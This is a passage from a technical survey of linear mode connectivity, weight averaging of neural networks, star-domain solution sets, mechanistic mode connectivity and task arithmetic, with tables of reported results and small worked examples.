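The paper describes the stitched networks' errors as close to the originals', which is fair for the best layers, but in the worst ones the error rises by about 5 points. Even so, B's later layers can use A's activations without any translation, which would be very unlikely if the two networks had arranged their features differently. This is better evidence of shared features than a low barrier, although it covers only networks with a common starting point.

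### Wide networks that average well without alignment

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged separately trained networks without reordering their neurons. As they widened the layers, the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily until it nearly matched that of the originals. The table shows the barriers at the midpoint for the widest networks, which were 32 times the normal width for ResNet-20 and 16 times for the others.

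| Network and data | Accuracy barrier, original order (points) | Accuracy barrier, aligned (points) | Loss barrier, original order | Loss barrier, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Fully connected, clothing | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

Each figure is an average over only three merges, and the results varied a good deal, so the table does not establish that alignment does harm at these widths. But alignment clearly isn't necessary, and randomly shuffling the neurons before averaging also made little difference.

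The loss barriers depend on *temperature calibration*, which adjusts a network's confidence by dividing all its class scores by one number. Ito and colleagues chose this number using 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. Without calibration, the loss at the midpoint stayed well above that of the original networks. Ito and colleagues also recomputed the batch normalization statistics of the averaged VGG and ResNet models. The network that performs well is therefore a corrected version of the averaged network, as with *REPAIR*.

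### Two networks side by side

A small example shows why the scores need rescaling. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and an output layer that scores two classes. A uses only the upper neuron in each hidden layer, and B uses only the lower one. All the weights along these two routes are 1, except that A's upper neuron contributes (8, 0) to the class scores and B's lower neuron contributes (4, 2). All other weights are zero. For x = 1, the layers of the original and averaged networks contain:

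| | A | B | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Second hidden layer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (¼, ¼) |
| Class scores | (8, 0) | (4, 2) | (1.5, 0.25) |

Averaging halves every weight, because each weight is zero in one of the two networks. Each layer therefore halves the signal again, and the final scores are one eighth of the sum (12, 2). Averaging the two networks' scores instead gives (6, 1), which is four times as large. Both methods pick the first class, but with a probability of 78% when the weights are averaged and 99% when the scores are. Multiplying the weight-averaged network's scores by 4 makes the two results identical.

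Ito and colleagues call the general pattern *layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity*:

h_ℓ(x; (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) = (1 − t)^ℓ·h_ℓ(x; θ_A) + t^ℓ·h_ℓ(x; θ_B)

Away from the midpoint, the nearer network quickly dominates. At t = 0.25 with three layers, A has a weight of 0.42 and B has a weight of 0.016, a ratio of 27 to 1.

If the layers have no constant terms, the pattern follows from weak additivity and *reciprocal orthogonality*, the condition that each network's weights map the other's activations to zero (W_A h_B = 0 and W_B h_A = 0). Multiplying the averaged weights by the averaged network's activations normally produces four terms. Reciprocal orthogonality removes the two that mix A with B, and each remaining term is multiplied by another factor of 1 − t or t.

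The measurements fit this account better as width increased. The size of W_A h_B relative to W_A h_A fell in every layer after the input. In the fully connected networks, the averaged network's activations shrank exponentially with depth, as the formula predicts. They didn't shrink this way in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, presumably because batch normalization restores their scale. At the last layer of the widest networks, the similarity between the averaged network's scores and the average of the original networks' scores was close to 1.

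Cosine similarities also need careful interpretation here, because ReLU looks fairly additive even on random data. Ito and colleagues prove that for two long vectors u and v of independent Gaussian numbers, the similarity between ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) approaches 0.93. Their widest networks scored higher. This seems to be because only a small share of neurons in each wide network is strongly active, and the two networks rarely use the same ones, so their signals rarely interfere with each other.

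### The role of weight decay

Ito and colleagues attribute the separation between the networks to low-rank weights, which both width and strong weight decay encourage, so width alone does not produce it. If A's weights respond to only a few of the many directions in a wide layer, B's activations will lie mostly outside those directions, and A's weights will respond to them only weakly. High-rank weights respond to almost any input, including B's activations.

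Their main experiments used a weight decay of 0.003. When they reduced it to 0.0001, wide VGG-11 and ResNet-20 models had large barriers again, and neither weak additivity nor reciprocal orthogonality held. For comparison, the wide ResNet-20s that Zhou and colleagues aligned were trained with a weight decay of 0.0005. Whether wide networks connect without alignment thus depends on how they are trained. Barriers also remained in all but the simplest case when they switched to Sophia, a second-order optimizer, and kept the other settings the same.

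Ito and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the loss is flatter in wide networks, so any move in weight space does less damage. They moved a network in a random direction by the distance to its partner, which did almost no harm in wide networks. But the random move also left the hidden activations nearly unchanged, whereas two separately trained networks have quite different activations. Flatness would not explain why the activations shrink with depth, or why the averaged network needs calibration.

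### Two incompatible explanations

Reciprocal orthogonality rules out commutativity in any network that works. If W_A h_B and W_B h_A are both zero, the commutativity equation becomes W_A h_A + W_B h_B = 0, so the two networks' signals to the next layer would have to cancel exactly. Ito and colleagues confirmed that commutativity fails almost completely in their unaligned networks. Wide unaligned networks can be averaged because each network's weights map the other's activations to nearly zero, whereas aligned networks can be averaged because the differences between them have little effect.

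The cosine test at the midpoint cannot distinguish these cases. At t = ½, exponential weighting makes each layer's activations (½)^ℓ·(h_A + h_B), which points in the same direction as the average. So the wide networks also satisfy the definition of LLFC at the midpoint, with a c that grows with depth. To identify the mechanism, one has to check the length of the activations or test other values of t.

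This weakens the inference from low barriers to shared features. Two wide networks could have learned entirely different features and still average well, because there is room for both sets of features. In their 2026 follow-up on reciprocal orthogonality, Ito and colleagues reorder neurons to reduce the interference between one network's weights and the other's activations, which is the opposite of making the two networks alike. The networks then connect at smaller widths.

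Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, tested the theory on another kind of ResNet-20, a Bayesian one in which training finds a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. If the halves of an averaged network don't interact, each half handles its own signal at half strength. The energy (squared length) of a layer's output relative to its input should then fall by a factor of 4. It fell by a factor of about 2.8 at normal width, 3.9 at 16 times that width and 3.8 at 32 times.

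Because its signal is weaker, an averaged network can be as accurate as the originals but much more sensitive to noise in its weights. A Bayesian network normally predicts by drawing many sets of weights at random around the means and averaging their outputs. As width increased, the barrier fell for the network that used only the means, but it stayed large for predictions averaged over random draws, because the random variation in the weights was as large as before while the signal had shrunk. Reducing the standard deviations along the path between the two original networks, down to half at the midpoint, removed most of the remaining barrier.

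### Models fine-tuned on different tasks

LMC compares losses on one task, so it says little about models fine-tuned on different tasks. Activations can still be compared. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that they often average in this case too. They use the term *cross-task linearity* when

h_ℓ(x; (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) ≈ (1 − t)·h_ℓ(x; θ_A) + t·h_ℓ(x; θ_B)

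for inputs from either task. This is LLFC with c close to 1, for two models that share a pretrained starting point.

In one experiment, they pretrained a small network on upright handwritten digits and fine-tuned copies on digits rotated by various angles. In another, they pretrained a ResNet-18 on five classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned copies on other groups of five. For each pair of copies, the averaged network's activations had nearly the same direction and length as the average of the two copies' activations. *SyMerge* (2024) reports a similar result for a vision transformer. One copy had learned to recognize scenes, and the other had learned one of seven other tasks. The similarity at the image encoder's output remained high even when the two copies' weights were averaged equally.

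The result also extends to models fine-tuned on the same task with different settings, as in *Model Soups*. Zhou and colleagues averaged the weights of several such vision transformers and compared the averaged model's activations with the average of the individual models' activations. The two were more similar than the averaged model was to each individual model, which is the stricter baseline. This helps explain why averaging weights can improve accuracy. Averaging the outputs of several models is known to cancel some of their individual errors, and averaging the weights gives approximately the same outputs while running only one model. Zhou and colleagues use the same idea to explain task arithmetic, the adding and subtracting of task vectors.

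Cross-task linearity seems to depend more on the pretraining two models share than on what they learn afterward. With more pretraining, the activations of a weight-averaged ResNet-18 came closer to the average of the two fine-tuned models' activations, while the length of fine-tuning had little effect. It also helped if the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data, but not if the two fine-tuning tasks resembled each other.

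Zhou and colleagues offer a partial theoretical explanation. For any single activation or output f, the error of the approximation is at most

½·t(1 − t)·λ·‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

plus higher-order terms, where λ measures how strongly f curves as the weights change. This resembles the earlier bound on the loss barrier, but it applies to the activations themselves. *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides some support. Its method of fine-tuning looks for flatter regions of the loss, and the resulting vision transformers came closer to cross-task linearity in every layer.

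The bound also suggests a modest interpretation of the finding, since any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, such as the one that fine-tuning usually covers. It is still surprising that the approximation works over distances at which the models have learned new tasks. If activations changed in exactly straight lines from the pretrained weights onward, one could replace a fine-tuned model with its first-order approximation at those weights without changing its performance. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed in 2023 that doing so reduces performance, both on single tasks and when combining tasks. Zhou and colleagues therefore claim only approximate linearity, and they leave a thorough study of large language models to future work.

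### Between networks and within one

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that, after pretraining, neural networks act roughly as linear maps from weights to activations. Their experiments keep the input fixed and vary the weights along a line between those of two networks. The linear representation hypothesis is a different claim, about how the activations of one network with fixed weights depend on the features of different inputs.

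Two networks with a single hidden neuron each can satisfy LLFC even when a feature of the input has no direction of its own in either network. Suppose the neuron's activation is ReLU(wx), with w = 1 in network A and w = 3 in network B. Averaging the weights gives w = 2, and for every x the resulting activation is exactly the average of the activations in A and B, so the hidden layer has LLFC with c = 1. Now take the feature "x is between 1 and 2". For positive x, the activation rises steadily with x in all three networks, so no threshold on the activation can separate these inputs from both the smaller and the larger ones.

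Conversely, averaging the weights of two networks can destroy a feature that both represent linearly. This happens in the two networks with their neurons in opposite orders, where the feature "x is positive" has the direction (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B.

When both kinds of linearity hold, they combine in a simple way. Suppose feature i has strength z_i(x) and direction a_i in A, and the same strength but direction b_i in B. With LLFC and c = 1, the activations of the averaged network are

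z₁(x)·[(1 − t)a₁ + tb₁] + z₂(x)·[(1 − t)a₂ + tb₂] + …

Each feature then also has a direction in the averaged network, unless a_i and b_i cancel. A linear probe that reads the feature correctly from both A and B will also read it correctly from the averaged network. In that case, LLFC preserves a linear representation that the original networks already had.

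## What a low-loss line shows about the set of solutions

Linear mode connectivity (LMC) does not by itself imply that solutions fill one convex region or that the two connected networks compute the same function. A loss barrier also does not by itself imply that two networks work in different ways. People draw all three conclusions, and the additional evidence is better for some than for others.

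### When every pair is connected

A set is *convex* if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose a network computes y = abx, with two weights a and b, and should output 0 for every input. The pair (a, b) is a solution whenever a or b is zero, so the solutions form a plus sign in the plane. The solution (0, 0) has a zero-loss line to every other solution. But halfway between the solutions (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), where the network outputs x, so the set is not convex. Two solutions can therefore each have a zero-loss line to a third without having one to each other. A set like this, which contains the line segments from at least one of its points to all the others, is a *star domain*.

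Three solutions can have a high-loss average even if the line between each pair has low loss. For example, if a network computes y = abcx and should always output zero, the weights (a, b, c) = (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) are all solutions. On the line between any two of them, one weight stays at zero, so the loss is zero. But their average is (1, 1, 1), which outputs x instead of zero. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) reports a mild version of this in fine-tuned text classifiers, where the loss rose slightly in the middle of some triangles whose corners were well connected.

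Showing that several networks lie in one convex low-loss region requires testing mixtures of all of them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes such a test, which Yunis and colleagues first published in 2022. It extends instability analysis from two copies of a partly trained network to many. After training the copies separately to completion, the researchers sampled random points from their *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the copies' weights.

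The experiments used several small image classifiers and a regression network. If the copies separated late enough, almost every sampled average had a lower training loss than the nearest finished copy, while random moves away from the copies almost always raised the loss. The hull also extended in as many dimensions as the number of copies allowed, even with 300 copies of LeNet. These results are much stronger evidence of a convex region than a low-loss line between two copies is.

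The region is convex only in the sense that averages of its members have low loss. The loss function curved slightly downward in some directions at nearly every point of training, and none of the measures of convexity changed noticeably when copies became connectable. Yunis suggests that the directions each weight matrix amplifies most settle early, so later copies share them. Sharing these directions correlates strongly with whether the average of two networks has low loss. Each hull contains the descendants of only one partly trained network, so the experiment does not show that all solutions belong to one region.

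### One order for every network

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two readings of the conjecture that reordering neurons removes the barrier between separately trained networks. *Weak* linear connectivity allows a different order for each pair of networks, while *strong* linear connectivity requires a single order for each network that connects it to all the others at once, as a convex set of solutions would require.

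To test the strong version, Sharma and colleagues aligned two networks to a third, but not to each other, and measured the barrier between the two. The barrier was lower than without alignment, and it fell further as the networks got wider. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds for sufficiently wide networks. They also found that one neuron order can connect two networks at every stage of training, and that the same order connects the second network to the other networks in the low-loss region around the first. This suggests that whole regions correspond to each other, but the order still depends on the pair of networks.

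Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, propose something weaker than convexity for networks of ordinary width. They conjecture that some solutions, which they call *star models*, have a low-loss line to every other solution after reordering. As networks get wider, more solutions become star models, until eventually nearly all of them are and the set is convex. They prove this last step only for two-layer linear networks with one input. To look for a star model θ in a real network, they:

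1. Train up to 50 source networks from separate random starts.
2. Before each pass through the data, use weight matching to align every source network with the current θ.
3. For each batch, pick a random source network θ_n and a random t, compute the loss at (1 − t)θ + tθ_n, and adjust θ to lower it.
4. Measure the barriers between the finished θ and networks that were not among the sources.

The barriers to the source networks were close to zero in the main CIFAR experiments, which is what the procedure trains for. The barriers to new networks are the real test:

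| Network and data | Barrier between two ordinary solutions | Barrier between star model and new solution | Training loss, ordinary | Training loss, star model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.634 | 1.729 | 0.001 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.905 | 0.756 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 5.948 | 2.794 | 0.711 | 1.380 |

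The star models are clearly better connected than ordinary solutions, but most of these barriers are far from zero. On ImageNet the star model's own loss is nearly twice that of an ordinary network, so it hardly counts as a solution. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that for ResNet-18 on CIFAR the barriers were still falling when they stopped at 50 source networks, so a better search might find better star models.

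Some of the improvement may come simply from being in the middle. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, derive an approximation for the barrier between two solutions with similar curvature:

barrier at t ≈ ½·t(1 − t)·(θ_B − θ_A)ᵀH(θ_B − θ_A)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the solutions. The formula ignores higher-order terms, but its predictions for copies of one ResNet-20 were about the right size. If many solutions are equally far apart, their average is closer to each of them than they are to one another by a factor of √2. If the curvature were also the same in all the relevant directions, the barrier between the average and each solution would be half as high as the barrier between two solutions. The star model's barrier on ImageNet is 47% of the ordinary one, close to the half expected from this rough argument. For ResNet-18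 on CIFAR-10 it is only 20%, which is therefore better evidence that star models are special.

### Low loss with different outputs

The loss condenses all of a network's outputs into one number, so different outputs can have the same loss. For squared error, let e be the difference between a network's outputs and the targets. If moving the weights changes the outputs by ΔF, the loss changes by

ΔL = 2⟨e, ΔF⟩ + ‖ΔF‖²

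where the angle brackets and the norm average over the examples. If the network fits the data exactly, e is zero, and a change of size 0.1 in the outputs raises the loss by only 0.01. Two networks with almost no training loss must therefore give nearly the same outputs on the training data, though less nearly than a flat graph of the loss suggests. On new data, where some error remains, the two terms can cancel, and the outputs can change without changing the loss at all.

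In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) look for *flat oceans*, which are convex sets of weights within which a network's outputs on a given dataset change by at most a small ε. In three small digit classifiers with 25,418 weights each, the flat oceans they constructed had about 4,100 dimensions on average and contained almost all the directions in which the loss had no measurable curvature. So in these networks, the loss is flat around a solution mostly because the outputs barely change.

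In a preliminary experiment, Lanzillotta and Hofmann copied partly trained digit classifiers, finished training both copies of each with different data orders, and tracked the loss and the outputs along the line between them. Most pairs had low loss along the line, and the outputs varied less than along lines between separately trained networks, especially when the copies were made late in training. But on 10,000 test images, the outputs varied visibly even where the loss and the error rate stayed stable. They counted a pair as connected if the loss rose by no more than ten times the average loss at the ends. This threshold is lenient, although the losses at the ends are very small after 500 passes through the data.

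Each copy's flat ocean is the set of directions that leave its outputs unchanged. Projecting the difference between the copies' weights onto one flat ocean and then onto the other preserved 33% of its length in the fully connected networks and 44% in the convolutional ones. Most of the distance between the copies therefore lies outside the directions known to be harmless to both.

The copies in the convex hulls also differed. In networks that did not fit their training data perfectly, Yunis found that all the copies in a hull classified substantially fewer examples correctly in common than an average copy did alone, and that copies across several hulls had even fewer in common. The size of these gaps is hard to interpret, because the set of shared correct answers can only shrink as more networks are included. Ten networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would all be right on only about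 35% of the examples. But the result shows that the copies did not all compute the same function, even though one could average their weights.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers that generalize differently

Juneja and colleagues studied the opposite inference, that models separated by a barrier behave differently. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned many times on each of three tasks. Runs on the same task differed only in the order of the data and, for two of the tasks, the random starting weights of the final classification layer. Neyshabur and colleagues had found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same weights, so one would expect none between these models either.

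The main task was MNLI, in which a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A model that only checks whether the same words appear would accept both. HANS is a diagnostic dataset of examples where this shortcut fails. The other tasks were QQP, in which a model predicts whether two questions are duplicates, and CoLA, in which it predicts whether a sentence is acceptable English. QQP's diagnostic set was PAWS, which has scrambled word order, and CoLA's consisted of sentences from different linguistics papers.

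To group the models, Juneja and colleagues measured the *convexity gap* of each pair, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, and then ran a standard clustering algorithm. The clustering used only the loss on ordinary validation data, not the diagnostic sets. Each task gave two clusters:

| Task and measure | Ordinary data, larger cluster | Ordinary data, smaller cluster | Diagnostic data, larger cluster | Diagnostic data, smaller cluster |
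|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The two clusters of MNLI models differ in accuracy by half a percentage point on ordinary data, but by 20 points on HANS pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. The 12 models in the smaller cluster behave as if sentences were unordered sets of words. The larger cluster seems to use grammar more, although its 30% accuracy on these pairs is below the 50% expected from guessing, and its models make more errors on a different kind of misleading example based on grammatical phrases.

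The other tasks are weaker evidence. For QQP, the clusters differ by only 0.012 on PAWS and are better separated on ordinary data. Juneja and colleagues concede that word order may not be the right way to describe the difference. For CoLA, the smaller cluster contains only one of the 48 models.

Differences in neuron order probably do not explain these barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment methods from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, the best match they found was the existing order. The models did not simply need more training, either. On QQP, models near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted toward the larger one, but those near the center of either cluster became more firmly part of it. Singh and colleagues saw something similar when they copied a ResNet-20 after a few passes through the data and kept training the copies. A ridge of high error appeared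 within 10 to 20 further passes and remained until the end of training.

However, barriers do not always sort models by behavior. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters. The distance between weights also predicted HANS accuracy very well, so the barrier may partly reflect how far apart the models had moved. Training the classification layer alone before fine-tuning the rest largely removed BERT's clusters but changed HANS performance only slightly.

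A low-loss curve can also pass through models that generalize differently from the models at both ends. Juneja and colleagues easily found curves joining the two MNLI clusters with nearly constant loss on ordinary data, but the loss on HANS peaked between the ends.

### Which attributes a network relies on

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, turn this idea into a general claim. They assume that each input is generated from independent attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. An *intervention* changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to it if giving that attribute random values leaves the average loss unchanged:

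L(θ; D) = average over a of L(θ; D with attribute i set to a)

Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same interventions. "Mechanism" here means the attributes a network's performance depends on, so two networks that use the same attributes through different internal steps count as similar. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions that cannot be linearly connected are mechanistically dissimilar.

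Their experiments add misleading cues to photographs. In one, each CIFAR-10 image has a small box whose position indicates the class. A network trained on these images learns to rely on the box, while one trained without boxes ignores it. The researchers found a curve between the two networks with low loss on the data used to fit it, but no low-loss straight line, even after aligning neurons.

They then fine-tuned box-reliant networks on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its original version and still relied on the box whenever one was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. Both changes also occurred when the box had perfectly predicted the class in the original training, because the network then had no other useful features to keep.

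This suggested a training method, *connectivity-based fine-tuning*. It adds one term that creates a barrier to the original network and another that makes the average internal activations for each class the same with and without the cue. In one test, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without them:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
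|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Correct box, picture from a random class | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The last row measures how often answers match the box's class, so a network that ignores the box should be near 10%. The new method removes the reliance on the box, but the barrier term is only partly responsible, since accuracy with random boxes was still 69.3% without it. The barrier term mattered more in a similar test on CIFAR-100, where removing it lowered the corresponding accuracy from 36.4% to 17.5%.

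### Barriers between networks that work the same way

The conjecture would be false if it ignored symmetry. A copy of a network with its neurons reordered computes the same function, so it has the same invariances, but there can be a high loss barrier between it and the original. Lubana and colleagues therefore restrict the formal claim to pairs that remain disconnected "up to architectural symmetries", although the paper's abstract omits this condition. In practice, they reorder neurons by activation matching before measuring the loss along the line. They leave out rescaling for much the same reason as Entezari and colleagues.

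This makes the claim coherent but hard to use. The matching algorithm is greedy, so a remaining barrier may only mean that the algorithm missed a good order. The barrier term in connectivity-based fine-tuning involves no matching, so a reordered copy of the original network could satisfy it without any change in behavior. The other parts of the training objective have to rule this out.

The two hand-built networks in *Git Re-Basin* are a further difficulty, because they have the same invariances but a loss barrier between them under every ordering of their hidden units. Lubana and colleagues can exclude this pair because their claim covers only solutions found by SGD, but the definition of mechanistic similarity does not rule out such pairs.

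Their appendix gives a proof for a simple case, a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its ReLU neurons. If two such networks fit the data exactly and the loss is zero along the line between them, then corresponding neurons must be on for the same inputs. ReLU is convex, so averaging the weights never raises a neuron's output above the average of its outputs in the two networks, and it lowers the output below that average when the neuron is on in one network and off in the other. This is the weak additivity condition again. They also argue that networks relying on attributes of different complexity, such as one that a single threshold can separate and one that needs several, cannot have matching neurons, and so cannot be linearly connected however their neurons are ordered.

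This result shows that certain differences in mechanism imply a barrier. The conjecture is the converse, that a barrier implies different mechanisms. Proving it would require showing that networks relying on the same attributes can always be aligned. The support for that is experimental. In the same simple setting, separately trained networks that relied on the same complex attribute became linearly connected once their neurons were reordered.

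## Adding and subtracting weight differences

Linear mode connectivity (LMC) concerns the networks that lie between two solutions. Adding weight changes together can also produce a network that isn't between any of the trained ones. If one copy of a pretrained model is trained to recognize traffic signs and another to recognize handwritten digits, adding both changes to the original weights often gives a network that does both tasks fairly well.

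### Addition, negation and analogy

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed three operations on task vectors, the differences τ = θ_ft − θ₀ between fine-tuned and pretrained weights:

- Addition, θ₀ + α(τ_A + τ_B), should give a model that does both tasks.
- Negation, θ₀ − ατ_A, should make the model worse at task A and leave the rest alone.
- Analogy, τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), should produce a vector for task D when D is to C as B is to A.

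The number α sets the strength of the change, and researchers usually choose it by trying several values on held-out data.

The addition experiments used CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the text prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", whose encoding is most similar to the picture's. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder separately on eight tasks, including car models, textures, satellite images and traffic signs. On average, a model with two added task vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, and a model with all eight kept 91.2%.

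"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested negation by fine-tuning GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed within half a point of the original.

The analogy experiment built a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews without any labeled Yelp reviews. It started from a vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on unlabeled Yelp text, and subtracted one from training on unlabeled Amazon text. With the smallest version of the language model T5, this raised accuracy from 88.6% with the Amazon classifier alone to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after training on labeled Yelp reviews. With T5-Large, the largest version in this experiment, the three figures were 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.5%. The analogy closed about half of the gap between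 the Amazon classifier and labeled Yelp training in the smallest model, but in T5-Large that gap was only half a percentage point.

All the vectors must be computed from the same pretrained weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks are usually almost at right angles, except when the tasks are similar, such as two kinds of digit recognition. They suggested that this is why the vectors interfere so little with each other.

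### When two effects add

Right angles alone can't be the explanation, because task vectors at right angles can still interact. Suppose a network has two weights and output y = ab, with a = b = 1 at the start. One task vector adds δ to a and the other adds δ to b, so the vectors are at right angles. Each alone changes the output by δ, but applying both gives (1 + δ)² = 1 + 2δ + δ², which differs from the sum of the separate changes by δ².

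| δ | Output with one change | Additive prediction for both | Actual output with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The interaction is a small part of the total for small changes, because δ² shrinks faster than δ. At δ = 0.1, the interaction adds 5% to the predicted change in the output, and at δ = 1 it adds 50%.

The same reasoning applies to a network of any size. Write f_lin for the first-order approximation that Millidge considered:

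f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇_θ f(x; θ₀)

Each entry of the gradient ∇_θ f is the rate at which the output changes when one weight changes. The approximation assumes that these rates stay fixed as the weights change. It is also called the *tangent approximation* because it replaces a curved surface with the plane that touches it at θ₀. In the example, both rates are 1 at the start, so the approximation predicts 1 + 2δ. In f_lin, the effects of two task vectors always add exactly.

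The tangent approximation becomes exact, under suitable conditions, as a network's width goes to infinity. Fine-tuning also tends to change the weights only slightly. Several researchers therefore suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuned models stay in the region where the approximation holds.

### Testing the tangent approximation

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this explanation on CLIP with the same eight tasks. They fine-tuned the models as usual, then applied the task vectors to f_lin instead of the real network. If fine-tuning had stayed within the range of the approximation, f_lin and the real network would have had similar accuracy. On single tasks, f_lin was clearly worse for every model size.

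Addition might still use only the linear part of each change, so they also added all eight vectors in both the real network and f_lin, choosing the best α for each. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks. The figures in parentheses are percentages of the accuracy that the same kind of model reaches when fine-tuned on each task alone.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
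| Pretrained model | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary vectors, real network | 71.4% (76.5) | 75.5% (80.0) | 85.1% (88.8) |
| Ordinary vectors, f_lin | 57.1% (81.9) | 65.0% (85.2) | 75.2% (90.0) |
| Vectors trained in f_lin, f_lin | 76.5% (85.4) | 81.3% (86.0) | 88.5% (93.5) |

Adding ordinary task vectors gives 10 to 14 points higher accuracy in the real network than in its tangent approximation, so the approximation cannot explain task arithmetic in ordinary networks. However, the approximation keeps a larger share of its single-task accuracy when the vectors are added, which suggests that they interfere less in it.

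The last row uses this observation by training f_lin itself on each task, instead of approximating a network after fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that this recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy, and that adding the resulting vectors gave results 3.4 to 5.8 points better than adding vectors from ordinary fine-tuning. Subtraction also worked better. With α limited so that the model kept 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, subtracting an ordinary vector lowered ViT-B/32's average accuracy on the target task from 48.4% to 24.0%, while subtracting one trained in f_lin lowered it to 10.9%. In both tests, the advantage was smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Training f_lin takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning.

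### Weight disentanglement

According to Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, what task arithmetic needs is *weight disentanglement*. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, and suppose that these sets don't overlap. A network is weight disentangled for the task vectors τ₁ to τ_T if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T) + g₀(x)

where g_t is zero for every input outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the D_t. For an input from task t, only one term is left, so the output depends on τ_t and on no other task vector. For an input from none of the tasks, the output is the pretrained model's.

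Task vectors can be added without interfering with each other even when their effects are not linear in the weights. The small network that computes |x₁ − x₂| has one neuron that is active when x₁ > x₂ and another that is active when x₂ > x₁. Doubling the weights into and out of the first neuron multiplies the output by 4 when x₁ is larger. For the input (1, 0), the output rises from 1 to 4, while the tangent approximation predicts 3. The change has no effect when x₂ is larger, so it can be combined with any change to the second neuron's outgoing weight, and each will have exactly the effect it had alone.

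Linearity does not guarantee disentanglement either. In f_lin, the second task's vector changes the output by τ₂·∇_θ f(x; θ₀), which may be large on the first task's inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained f_lin on each task from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The resulting ViT-B/32 models averaged 27.8% accuracy on their own tasks. Adding their task vectors gave 3.8%, worse than the untrained network's 5.3%, even though the vectors' effects on the output add exactly in f_lin. Ordinary fine-tuning from random weights gave 48.5% on single tasks and 5.5% after addition. Pretraining must therefore supply something besides linearity, namely weight changes that affect the output only on their own task's inputs.

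One way to measure how far real networks meet the condition is to count how often adding a second task's vector changes the predicted class on the first task's inputs, and vice versa. In CLIP, these changes were rare near the pretrained weights and became common when either vector was scaled by a factor α above 1.

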